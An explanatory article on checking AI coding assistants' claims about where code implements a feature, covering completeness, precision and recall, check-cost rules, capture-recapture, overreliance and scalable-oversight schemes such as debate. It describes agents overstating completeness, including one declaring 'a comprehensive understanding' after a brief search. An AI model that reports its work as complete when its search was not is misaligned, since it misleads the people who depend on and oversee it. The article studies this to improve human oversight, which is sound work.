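# Verifying AI claims about where functionality lives in unfamiliar codebases

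## What a claim about where code lives asserts

Feature location is the task of finding the source code that implements a behaviour visible to a program's users. Anyone who wants to fix or change the behaviour has to do this first. In *Feature Location in Source Code*, a survey of 89 articles published between 1992 and 2011, Dit, Revelle and colleagues count it among the most frequent activities in software maintenance. People can now ask an AI assistant where a program does a certain thing, and the assistant replies with files, functions and line numbers. Such a reply is a location claim, and the person who receives it has often never read the code.

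A codebase, or repository, consists of a software project's source files and the history of their changes. Programmers divide each file into functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job. A function usually does part of its job by calling other functions, which means running them and waiting for their results. Values that people want to change without rewriting code, such as a time limit or the address of a database, are usually kept in separate configuration files. Most projects also contain tests, small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with what was expected. Projects also keep records of how changes were made. Someone reports a bug or requests a new behaviour in an issue, and someone else proposes altered code in a pull request, which other project members review before merging it.

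The code for one behaviour can be spread across many parts of a program. *Identifying Crosscutting Concerns Using Fan-in Analysis* calls this "scattering" and gives the code that traces a program's execution as an example. It calls the consequence "tangling", where code with one main job also contains bits of several others. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) measured scattering in ZeroClaw, an open-source program of 200 files and about 136,000 lines, by searching for characteristic words. The search matched 29 files across 8 modules for rate limiting, which refuses requests that arrive too often, and 128 files for configuration. Some of those files may only mention the subject, but this does not affect the finding that ZeroClaw has three independent implementations of rate limiting: one in the security policy, one in the gateway that receives outside requests, and a set of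 improvised checks inside individual tools. An answer that names one function as the place where ZeroClaw limits requests is therefore wrong.

### How a coding agent arrives at a location claim

A coding agent is a language model that searches, reads, runs and edits code in repeated steps. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine that most commercial assistants share. The agent turns the question into keywords, searches all the files for them with a text-search program such as grep, opens the promising matches, revises its guess and searches again. One search agent in *CodeScout* (2026) has similar instructions: search for a wide range of keywords, read promising files in chunks, eliminate false positives, confirm the list and stop.

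An agent's final answer can be just a list of code locations. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), the agent submits a list with the most important entry first, and each entry is a file path, a path with a line range, or a path with a function name. Assistants that talk to people give the same information in prose. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) study agents that use a text search, a file viewer and a read-only command line, then write a free-form explanation citing code from several files. Their two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, made roughly 15 to 20 tool calls per question before any further training.

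Larger models vary more in how much they read. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs in which agents tried to resolve issues. On a common set of 110 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13 actions per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 48, and reading files made up a little under a third of the work for both. Reading has also become more selective. Under a plain command-line setup, 7% of Claude Opus 4.6's reads used a command that prints only a chosen range of lines, compared with 58% of Opus 5's. This is a sensible way to work, and skilled programmers do it too, but it means that an agent can cite a function from a file of which it has seen only forty lines.

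A search of this kind can miss things for reasons largely unrelated to the model's capability. Text search finds only what the searcher can name, and Dit and colleagues describe the chance of guessing the vocabulary of unfamiliar code as relatively low. A language model can try a dozen synonyms in a minute, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Text search also doesn't show which function calls which, or which code a setting affects. Lin and colleagues give the example of a single timeout in a configuration file that controls three components in three different modules. Among the failures of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.1-codex, they found cases where it stopped at the line that calls a function and never reached the function that does the work. Some tools can trace these connections, but when the same researchers offered one to their agent in a 20-task pilot, it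 still mostly used plain text search.

The tools also have gaps, so an agent that reports "I found nothing else" may have missed something. According to Anthropic's tool reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, the tool that finds every reference to a function is inactive until the user installs a plugin. The dedicated text-search tool, which is on by default only on Windows, skips files that the project's version-control system is set to ignore, and these often include local settings files. Until Anthropic fixed the problem in version 2.1.208, the text-search tool also returned "No files found" when it could not parse a search pattern, even if the text was there.

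An agent exploring a codebase has to decide for itself when it has seen enough. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) recorded 408 runs in which an agent explored six real codebases until it chose to stop or reached a turn limit. Large regions of the code stayed unvisited. They then had language models score how much each step relied on the code itself rather than on the model's expectations of such a program. For tasks that asked the agent to trace a feature, navigation steps averaged 0.71 out of 1 and written conclusions 0.59. With Qwen3.5 the gap was wider, at 0.71 against 0.39. The models in the study (the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) are old by now, and model judges are imprecise, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, it is plausible that agents rely on the code while searching it but partly on habit when summarising what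 they found.

An AI can also answer without running anything. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying, and says that a question about a codebase "might only need context gathering".

### The password-reset example

Suppose a company's website lets customers who have forgotten their password request a reset link by email, and limits the number of emails so that a stranger cannot flood someone's inbox. Staff at one large customer complain that their reset emails do not arrive, and an engineer who joined last week gets the job of raising the limit. The engineer asks an AI assistant where the limit is, and the assistant replies that the function `check_reset_quota`, in `accounts/reset.py`, lines 88 to 104, enforces a limit of three emails per account per hour, and that the limit is enforced nowhere else.

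The function is real and does exactly that. But `deploy/gateway.yaml` sets a second limit. This file configures the gateway, the program that receives every request before the website's own code does. One entry allows each network address twenty requests an hour to `/account/recover`, and the customer's staff all share one address. A search for "password", "reset", "email" or "quota" doesn't find the entry because it contains none of those words. The engineer raises the number in the function and the tests pass, but the complaints continue.

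The assistant's one sentence holds four assertions, which can fail separately.

The simplest assertion is that the file exists, contains a function of the given name, and has that function at the given lines. An engineer can check all three by opening the version of the file that the agent read. The version matters because adding a few lines near the top of a file shifts every line number below them.

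The claim also asserts implementation, meaning that the function does what the assistant says it does. A function called `check_reset_quota` might only count emails for a monthly report, or it might limit sign-in attempts after a reset. Names in code are often out of date, so somebody has to read the function's code, and usually some of the functions it calls, to check what it does.

Deployment is the assertion that the program on the company's servers runs this code when a customer asks for a reset. A function can do the right thing but never run in production. Codebases accumulate functions that nothing calls any more, code that a setting switches off, and code that only the tests use. An engineer can find such a function correct and edit it without changing anything a customer will notice.

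Completeness is the assertion that the functionality lives nowhere else, and it is the only one of the four assertions in the example that is false. A few lines of code are enough to show that a function exists, but showing that nothing else limits reset emails requires the whole codebase, including configuration files, and sometimes settings stored outside it. An agent that has opened twenty of two thousand files can support the assertion only indirectly, by arguing that its searches would have found anything relevant.

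In the older literature, Dit and colleagues define feature location as finding an *initial* place in the code, and they leave everything else that a change affects to a separate activity, impact analysis. An assistant that adds "and nowhere else" claims much more than a starting point. Leaving those words out hardly helps, because a person who asks where the limit is and hears about one function will assume it is the only one. There is also no simple mechanical way to find every place. Following the links between pieces of code tends to return many irrelevant places, according to the same survey, while recording what runs misses whatever the chosen scenario did not trigger. If the engineer recorded one reset request on a laptop with no gateway, the record would show `check_reset_quota` and no sign of a second limit.

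### False locations, omissions, precision and recall

A location claim can be wrong in two ways. A false location is a claimed place that does not exist or does not implement the behaviour. An omission is a place the claim leaves out even though it implements part of the behaviour, such as the entry in the gateway's configuration file.

Researchers count both kinds of error against a gold set, the locations that a benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks with known answers) treats as correct. Precision is the share of claimed locations that are in the gold set. Recall is the share of the gold set that the claim contains. Suppose an agent claims four functions, three of them are correct, and the gold set has six:

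- precision = 3 / 4 = 75%
- recall = 3 / 6 = 50%

That claim has one false location and three omissions. The password-reset claim names one of the two locations in the gold set and no others, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. An agent can always raise recall by claiming more locations, even to the point of uselessly naming every file in the project, so recall is not very informative unless precision is reported with it.

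Lin and colleagues use an all-or-nothing measure instead. They count a task as a success only if the agent's top few candidates include every function in the gold set, so the password-reset claim fails. This rule matters more when the behaviour is spread across several functions. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, 35.8% of the tasks have two or more correct functions, compared with 16% of the 274 tasks they took from SWE-bench Lite. An agent that always stopped at the first correct function would do well on the Lite tasks and noticeably worse on Verified.

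### Why this is an oversight problem

Measuring precision and recall requires a gold set, which the engineer does not have. In AI safety, oversight means people's ability to judge and correct what an AI system does, and it becomes hard when the person in charge could not have produced the answer. Dit and colleagues illustrate feature location with Alice, a new developer who has a bug to fix, too little documentation and no access to the people who wrote the code. All she can do is search by hand. With an assistant, Alice has an answer within minutes, but she still doesn't know the code well enough to check it from memory. A colleague with ten years on the project might ask about the gateway. Alice can open `accounts/reset.py` and find a function that does what the assistant described. That check is worth doing, but it doesn't cover `gateway.yaml`, and it may even make her more confident in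 the part of the answer that is false.

The form of an answer doesn't show whether it is complete. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, the agent submits only a list of locations. The list has no place for the searches it ran, the directories it never opened, or any degree of doubt, so a list with three omissions looks like a complete one. Prose answers add reassuring phrases, but these are poor evidence of completeness. In one example from Choi and colleagues, an agent said after 11 tool calls that it had "a comprehensive understanding" of how a Python tool finds its interpreters, then wrote an answer that scored 41 out of 50. They had trained that model on passages that declare the gathered information sufficient, so the phrase reflects the training at least as much as the search. A version trained without those passages wrote at the same point that it had "a good understanding", then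 made 18 more calls and scored 32.

Sometimes even the model that writes the reply does not have the search in its context. When Claude Code hands a search to a sub-agent, a second copy with its own context, the main agent gets back only the final result, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Alice could ask the same question twice. Lin and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same issue can visit different files and take different numbers of steps. If the two replies differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but she won't know which. Matching replies could still be wrong, because both may have come from a search for the word "reset".

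## How much checking a location claim is worth

Some claims take more time to check than an error would waste. An engineer who asks an assistant forty questions in a day cannot repeat every search and usually does not need to. How much checking is sensible depends on how likely an error is, how much damage it would do, and whether the available check could reveal it.

### What each part of a claim costs to check

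A script can check existence with one lookup. Checking implementation means reading some of the code or running it. Checking deployment means looking at the live system's settings or an execution trace, a record of which code ran while the program did something. Completeness, the claim that the functionality lives nowhere else, takes the most work to check because it requires searching the whole codebase.

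For the positive parts of a location claim, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Finding a function in unfamiliar code might take an hour, and confirming it a few minutes, because the answer identifies the code to read. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scientific problems where the gap between finding and checking varies widely. On one kind of DNA problem, language models almost never produced a correct answer, but several could still tell valid candidates from invalid ones. On problems about resistor networks, a checker had to reconstruct the solution, and models that failed at the reconstruction also misjudged the answers. A claim that the functionality is "nowhere else" is like the resistor problems, because the checker has to repeat the original search.

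Volunteers met this difficulty in November 2026 while tidying a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and an AI system wrote most of it. The volunteers wanted to delete unused declarations (named definitions and theorems). *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026) describes a pull request that removed eight declarations after a text search for uses. The search had missed one use of `thzero` because it appeared after a dot, as `V.thzero`. The build broke, and three minutes after the merge a second pull request restored six of the eight.

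The same researchers then built an index from the compiled files, which record the references that Lean itself resolved. In this index, 454,574 declarations were not used by any other file, but 96.5% of these were used inside their own file. On 1,000 randomly chosen modules, a simple text matcher found 16% of the uses in other files, and a more careful one found 45%.

With such an index, you can check whether something is unused by looking it up, so a complete check doesn't always take much work. Lean is an unusually favourable case, though. Ordinary software also depends on configuration files and on names that the program assembles while it runs, and a compiler's index can miss both.

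### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth doing when

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, and L is the loss that catching it would avoid. L is smaller than the whole cost of the error, because someone who discovers a wrong location still has to find the right one.

Suppose a check takes one minute, catches half of all errors, and saves an hour each time it catches one:

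- at p = 20%, the check is worth 0.20 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes
- at p = 1%, it is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.3 minutes

The engineer should do the check in the first case and skip it in the second. The break-even point is p = c / (d × L), or about 3.3%.

The rule works better on the separate parts of a claim than on the whole claim, mainly because d differs between errors. Trying to open the named function will almost certainly reveal if it doesn't exist, so d is close to 1 for that error. For an omission somewhere else, such as the second limit on password-reset emails, d is zero, so the check is worth nothing against that error, however large the loss. High stakes then justify a different check rather than a second reading of the same function.

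L also depends on how soon someone notices an error. The Lean volunteers lost little when they deleted the wrong declarations, because the build failed and the fix took minutes. A quick text search was therefore a defensible check, even though text searches miss so much. The same search is a poor basis for a change if customer complaints would be the only sign that it had failed.

Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly objects to a correct claim with probability f, and each such objection takes A minutes to investigate, the condition becomes

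c + (1 − p) × f × A < p × d × L

With f = 10% and A = 15 minutes, the one-minute check takes an average of 2.2 minutes at p = 20% once false alarms are included, still well below the 6 minutes it saves. At p = 1%, it takes about 2.5 minutes and saves 0.3. False alarms raise the break-even error rate from 3.3% to about 7.9%, so even a modest rate of them can make a quick check not worth doing.

AI checkers can raise many false alarms. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models look for security flaws in ten small JavaScript programs, running each configuration five times per program. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query. The function cited in those reports, `dbQuery`, only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. The reference set was the findings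 of a code scanner that Snyk sells. Overall, 41% of the reports from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting fell outside that set, compared with under 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 at medium. Sonnet also found more of the reference flaws, at 81% against 68%. The 41% overstates the false alarms, because in at least one program the models had probably found a real flaw that the scanner missed. Newer models have since replaced both.

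Automation doesn't make c zero either. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that adding a single automated verifier to a language model's output multiplied the delay by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. People also shouldn't leave the decision about whether to check entirely to the model. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, and skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. A Claude Sonnet model paid for the test in 29 of those 32, and a Gemini model in 26.

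### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The rule requires a value for p, but published scores come from other codebases and often from older models. A team can estimate its own p by thoroughly checking a random sample of past claims. If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the chance of n clean results in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Thirty clean checks therefore put the upper bound at about 10%, and three hundred put it at about 1%. To get below the 3.3% break-even point from the first example, a team needs about ninety.

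That bound assumes the check catches every error. If it catches only a fraction d of errors, the bound applies to p × d, so the bound on p is 3/(n × d). Thirty clean results from a check that catches half of all errors show only that p is below about 20%. When d is close to zero, the bound is useless. For example, a team that opens three hundred named functions and finds them all has good evidence that its assistant rarely invents functions, but no evidence about how often it omits them.

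The sample also has to resemble the claims the team will rely on. An error rate of 2% could be an average of almost no errors on features that sit in one file and many errors on features scattered across ten. In that case the team should check every claim about scattered features and few of the others. If the risk, the stakes and the effort of checking were the same for every claim, the rule would give the same result each time, and the team should check all of them or none, apart from an occasional sample to see whether p had changed. A new version of the model is a good reason to take such a sample.

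### Estimating what two searches missed

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a fjord by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012) trace this method, called capture–recapture, to work by Petersen in 1896 in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read the same document.

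It can be applied to code locations too. Suppose one search finds 6 places, another finds 5, and 4 places are on both lists. The second search found 4 of the first search's 6, so its recall is about two thirds. If its 5 places are two thirds of the total, the total is 7.5:

N ≈ (6 × 5) / 4 = 7.5

Together the searches found 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 different places, so the estimate is that half a place is missing.

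With numbers this small, the estimate is much less certain than it looks. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated two-person inspections in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* and recommended Chapman's correction, which gives 0.4 missing places here. Webster and Kemp derived the full probability distribution and found that Chapman's figure is often too low. If the searches try to find everything and every total is equally likely beforehand, their distribution gives an average of about 1.5 missing places and a roughly 58% chance that at least one is missing. Their formula for searches that stop at a preset number of finds gives 3.

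The larger problem is independence. The formula assumes that a place on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. El-Emam and Laitenberger express this as an odds ratio of 1. If the odds ratio is α, the number of missing places is

α × (2 × 1) / 4

where 2 and 1 are the places that only one search found. With α = 1 this is the half place from before, and with α = 10 it is five. The two lists can't reveal α, because calculating it requires the number of places that both searches missed.

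Human inspectors already violate the assumption, since some defects are hard for everyone to find. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared estimates with known defect counts in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

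Two runs of the same language model violate the independence assumption much more badly. In the experiment by Tal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting matched the same 25 reference flaws in all five runs. Capture–recapture on any two of those runs estimates a total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25 flaws, which implies that the model missed none. Its recall was actually 68%, because repeating the search had shown only that the model was consistent.

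Different models can also stop searching too early in the same way. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of flaws in C files that contained one flaw each, but only 46% in files with nine, though almost everything it listed was correct. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and newer ones may keep searching for longer. But if two searchers both stop after the obvious places, their lists will agree closely and the estimate will be too low.

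A second search of a different kind helps more than repeating the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate from incomplete logs how many actions AI agents had taken. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. When a different kind of record was added, the final state of the system the agents had changed, the interval from a similar estimate contained the true count in 269 of the 277. The study used a single test system, built so that outages would hit both logs together, and excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. Still, an engineer who wants to know what a text search missed would do better to compare it with an execution trace than with another text search.

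False locations raise the estimated total instead, because each one lengthens a list without adding to the overlap. When Takamatsu and colleagues compared a text matcher of 82% precision with their complete index, the estimate was 1.22 times too high (1 / 0.82). Anyone using the method should therefore remove false locations from both lists first.

### Why people accept answers without checking

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had mostly found that showing people an explanation didn't reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They argue that checking the explanation in the earlier experiments took about as much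 effort as doing the task, so it made sense for people not to check.

Researchers gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI that recommended one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were hard work to solve alone. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would help in the medium ones.

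The effort of reading the explanation also affected overreliance. Participants who got the route as written directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it highlighted. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In terms of the cost rule, people checked more when c fell or L rose.

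Every wrong answer in these experiments contained a visible error, and unlike a location claim, no answer could be incomplete, because the maze had only one true exit. A link to the exact line of code, like the highlighted route, makes existence and implementation easier to check, but not completeness. If people check more when checking takes less effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, people with better links will catch more false locations but about as many omissions as before.

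Later studies suggest that the effort of checking doesn't fully explain overreliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one of the available fact-checking tools, yet overreliance persisted. Some people asked the chatbot that had given the answer to verify it. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that wrote warmly, specifically when it was wrong. A warm tone doesn't make checking harder or mistakes less serious, but it may lower people's estimate of p. The maze experiments can't show how much this matters, because the researchers held trust as constant as they could.

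People's descriptions of their own checking habits partly fit the cost–benefit account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they checked a language model's output selectively, 38% said always and 11% said never. A quarter said they decided based on the likely consequences of an error, which is roughly the role of L. The 38% is hard to take literally, because someone who only opens every function an assistant names may sincerely report always checking.

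### Breaking a claim into parts that a weaker judge can check

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A central hope is that a judge who could not have produced an answer can still evaluate it if someone breaks it into small enough parts. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides until the dispute comes down to a point the judge can settle. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observe in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that debate and related schemes all depend on the check remaining informative when the model being examined is wrong.

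Breaking a claim into parts works well when the claim is about what a function does. For example, a claim that a function allows three emails an hour breaks down into a line that counts recent emails, a line that compares the count with three, and a line that refuses the request. A newcomer can check each line in about a minute.

The claim that the functionality is "nowhere else" can also be split into smaller claims, but there is one for every file. At a minute each, 2,000 files take 33 hours to check, and the check prevents a loss of perhaps one hour. An AI checker could spare people that reading, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the files, someone would have to investigate 20 false alarms, which takes five hours at 15 minutes each. Some of the smaller claims also can't be judged from one file alone. For example, a setting that limits requests to a web address affects password resets only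 if that address is the reset page, and the file with the setting may not include that information.

An assistant could instead report which words it searched for, in which directories, and what it found. A judge can rerun each search in seconds. But the results support "nowhere else" only if any relevant code would have matched one of the searches. That assumption is the part most likely to be false, and breaking the rest of the claim into smaller parts doesn't test it.

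Debate makes omissions easier to check. The opposing model only has to name one place that the first model missed, not prove anything about the whole codebase, and the judge can check that place like any other positive claim. If the opponent finds nothing, that is evidence of completeness only to the extent that the opponent would have found what the first model missed.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

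p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model has a 30% chance of missing a particular place. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. In tests on short factual statements, using readings of the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With those correlations, both models would miss the place 16.6% and 14.5% of the time, respectively. If each model's miss rate fell to 20% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both would miss it about 10% of the time. A more thorough opponent therefore helps more here than one from a different family. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families also made little consistent difference to how often both accepted a false statement.

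Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. Better models alone may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

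None of these studies measured searches for code, where the correlation could be lower or higher. It seems more likely to be higher when both models rely on the same text-search tool, because each will miss code that doesn't match its search terms. A compiled index or an execution trace also misses some code, but for reasons that have little to do with wording, so either may be a better check than a second language model.

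## Benchmarks in which people marked where features are implemented

Researchers tried to automate feature location for decades before language models could do it, and they needed gold sets to test their techniques. Scores on these benchmarks were often low and depended heavily on how people had decided which code implemented each feature.

### Searching text, structure and execution

Most of the techniques that Dit and colleagues surveyed analyse a program's text, its structure or its execution.

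Textual techniques compare the words of a query with the names and comments in the code. Unlike a plain text search, information retrieval scores every function and lists the best matches first. In the vector space model, a function scores highly if it shares many words with the query. Latent semantic indexing also groups words that tend to appear in the same functions, so a query about "colour" can match code that only mentions "pixel". Latent Dirichlet allocation builds similar groups with a probabilistic model. All of these techniques work badly if programmers chose poor names.

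Structural techniques start from a piece of code already known to be relevant and follow its connections. For example, if a function has only one caller, and that caller belongs to the feature, the function probably does too. Techniques based on execution compare a recording of a run that uses the feature with one of a run that doesn't, and keep the code that ran only in the first. It can be hard to write a scenario that uses only one feature, so unrelated code gets included. Many researchers therefore combined several types of analysis, much as coding agents do.

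### How researchers decided which code was correct

Developers can record where a feature is implemented as they write it, or someone can try to work it out later. *A Taxonomy of Functional Security Features and How They Can Be Located* (2025) describes doing this later by hand as laborious and error-prone, so existing records are attractive to benchmark builders.

Large public benchmarks were scarce when Xing, Xue and Jarzabek (2013) published *A Large Scale Linux-Kernel Based Benchmark for Feature Location Research*, which links features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to the units of code that implement them. In Eclipse, a family of programming tools, each feature already comes with a list of the plugins (installable components) that implement it. *Feature location benchmark for extractive software product line adoption research* (Martinez, Ziadi and colleagues,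 2018) uses these lists for ten yearly releases, which grew from 91 features and 484 plugins in 2008 to 564 features and 2,614 plugins in 2017. Plugins are large, so someone who knows the right one may still have a lot of code to read.

ArgoUML, a Java program of about 120,000 lines for drawing software diagrams, offers much finer detail. In 2011 Couto, Valente and Figueiredo located the code of eight optional features by hand and put markers around it, so that a build tool could leave out any combination of them. This turned ArgoUML into a product line, a family of related programs built from shared code, with 256 possible variants. In 2018 Martinez, Ordoñez and colleagues converted the markers into a gold set for *Feature Location Benchmark with ArgoUML SPL*. The features range from 1,579 lines for one type of diagram to 16,319 for a set of "design critics" that suggest improvements while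 the user draws. Logging takes up only 2,159 lines, but they are scattered across 1,287 pieces.

A technique has to report which classes and methods (functions that belong to a class) depend on each feature, and find code that is present only when two features are both switched on. The benchmark's scripts remove the marker comments, which would give away the answers. Critics object that variants built this way are unrealistic, since companies that copy a program for different customers usually let the copies diverge. An advantage is that anyone can test the markers by leaving out the marked code. If the markers are right, the program should still build but lack the feature.

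Researchers build many other gold sets by treating the functions that developers changed to resolve a past issue as the correct answer. Eaddy and colleagues instead worked through the JavaScript specification to mark features in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript. They counted code as part of a feature if removing the feature would mean removing or altering that code.

These rules can lead to different labels for ordinary code. In the password-reset example, suppose one function sends all of the company's emails. It runs during every reset, but the company would keep it after dropping password resets, so under the removal rule it isn't part of the feature. Under the past-changes rule, the entry in `gateway.yaml` belongs to the limit only if somebody edited it while resolving the issue. If the developer who resolved an earlier complaint also overlooked the gateway, an assistant that correctly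 found both limits would get a lower precision score.

### What the text techniques scored

In *An empirical assessment of baseline feature location techniques* (2019), Razzaq, Le Gear and colleagues tested eight implementations of the three text models on twelve sets of features. They cut each ranked list at one, two, and so on up to ten times the size of the gold set, then averaged the results. This inflates recall, because the average list is 5.5 times as long as the gold set. It also limits precision, which could average only about 29% even with a perfect ranking.

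They also measured how near the top of the list the first correct method appeared. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by that position, so it is 1 if the first entry is always correct and 0.5 if the second always is. The best technique overall was a vector space model built on the Lucene search library. Some of its results were:

| Program | Source of the gold set | Features | Methods in program | Recall | Mean reciprocal rank |
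|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino | Removal rule, past changes, documents | 328 | 2,801 | 75% | 1.00 |
| jEdit | Past changes | 150 | 6,413 | 36% | 0.39 |
| ArgoUML product line | Markers | 23 | 14,654 | 28% | 0.17 |
| ArgoUML | Past changes | 91 | 14,597 | 19% | 0.21 |
| iBatis | Removal rule, past changes, documents | 85 | 1,869 | 2% | 0.03 |
| Eclipse | Past changes | 45 | 123,732 | 0% | 0.02 |

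(The 23 features of the product line are the original eight plus 15 combinations and exclusions.)

The choice of program affected the results more than the choice of technique. On Rhino, the best and worst techniques were less than five percentage points apart in recall, while the Lucene model's recall fell by 75 points between Rhino and Eclipse. Size explains only part of the difference between programs, since iBatis is smaller than Rhino and has the same kind of gold set. Six of the eight techniques achieved a perfect reciprocal rank on Rhino, including one that did badly almost everywhere else, so the perfect score probably reflects something about the benchmark.

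The two ArgoUML rows are the most useful comparison because they describe nearly the same program with different gold sets. Recall was higher when the gold set came from the markers, but the first correct method ranked higher when it came from past changes. The features and query wording also differ, so the gold sets may not fully explain these results. Still, the same technique could look better or worse at finding all the correct methods depending on which benchmark a researcher chose.

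*The State of Empirical Evaluation in Static Feature Location* (2019), a review by Razzaq and colleagues, covers 170 articles from 2000 to 2015. Between them, the articles used more than 60 measures, 272 programs and 235 benchmarks. About 95% proposed a new technique. Researchers evaluated 69% of the new techniques with standard empirical methods, but only 9% of those evaluations included a baseline that would let readers compare one article with another. The reviewers thought other researchers could reproduce perhaps 27% of the techniques from the published material.

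Even comparisons against the same baseline could mislead. On the ArgoUML product line, two implementations of latent semantic indexing differed by 27% in recall and 84% in mean reciprocal rank, so a claim to beat latent semantic indexing is not very informative without details of the implementation. *Feature Location*, by Buckley, Exton and Razzaq, cites two studies, from 2011 and 2015, with contradictory findings about the three text models.

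Researchers also differed in whether they wanted nearly all of a feature's code or only a starting point. Mean reciprocal rank suits the second goal because it depends only on how high a technique ranks its first correct entry. In the password-reset example, an assistant that names `check_reset_quota` first would get a perfect score of 1, whatever it lists next.

### Whether people agree on where a feature is

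*The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) named the difficulty of matching human ideas about a program with the code that implements them. Researchers who use a gold set assume that this match has a correct answer. *An Empirical Study of the Concept Assignment Problem* (Robillard, Shepherd and colleagues, 2007) tested how much people agree on that answer.

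The benchmark covers 16 features, such as playing a song in a music player or zooming in on a diagram, in four Java programs of about 23,000 to 70,000 lines. Twenty-three people took part, and three of them mapped each feature. Each person explored the code with ordinary programming tools and listed the relevant methods and fields (stored values). They were asked to include anything that would be useful to know when modifying the feature later, but not much more than 20 items.

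For two lists A and B, the researchers defined agreement as

2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the number of items on both lists. Two lists of ten items with five in common have an agreement of 50%. This is the same quantity as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean), with one person's list as the gold set for the other's.

The average agreement was 34%. It was highest, at 61%, for downloading and storing small pictures in an auction program. It was 0% for undoing the creation of a node in a mind-mapping program, where the three people listed 16, 3 and 9 items and no item appeared on two lists. On average, the three people together listed 29.4 different items per feature, of which at least two people chose 9.1 and all three chose 2.4.

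If a benchmark's gold set contained every item listed by at least two of the three people, the participants' own lists would have had a precision of about 50% and a recall of about 75%, calculated from the published counts. Both figures are inflated because each person's own list helped decide the majority.

The 34% reflects both differences of opinion and mistakes, since some people surely left out code because they never found it. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and did not record their experience, so nobody can separate the two. The limit of about 20 items also makes lists differ more when a feature is large, since three people who agree that 60 items are relevant may each pick a different 20. Developers who knew the programs well and had no limit on list length might have agreed more.

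Benchmark builders can reduce the disagreement by discarding disputed cases. For Rhino, Razzaq and colleagues combined the mapping based on the removal rule with one based on past changes, which left fewer features because the two mappings sometimes disagreed. The remaining gold set is easier to trust, but it may overrepresent features with clear boundaries. Scores on such a benchmark could then overstate performance on the features people most need help with.

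### When an AI answer counts as wrong

If human lists overlap this little, an AI answer with 50% precision against one person's list may be no worse than a competent colleague's. The score is still useful for comparing two models on the same gold set, but it doesn't mean half of the answer was false.

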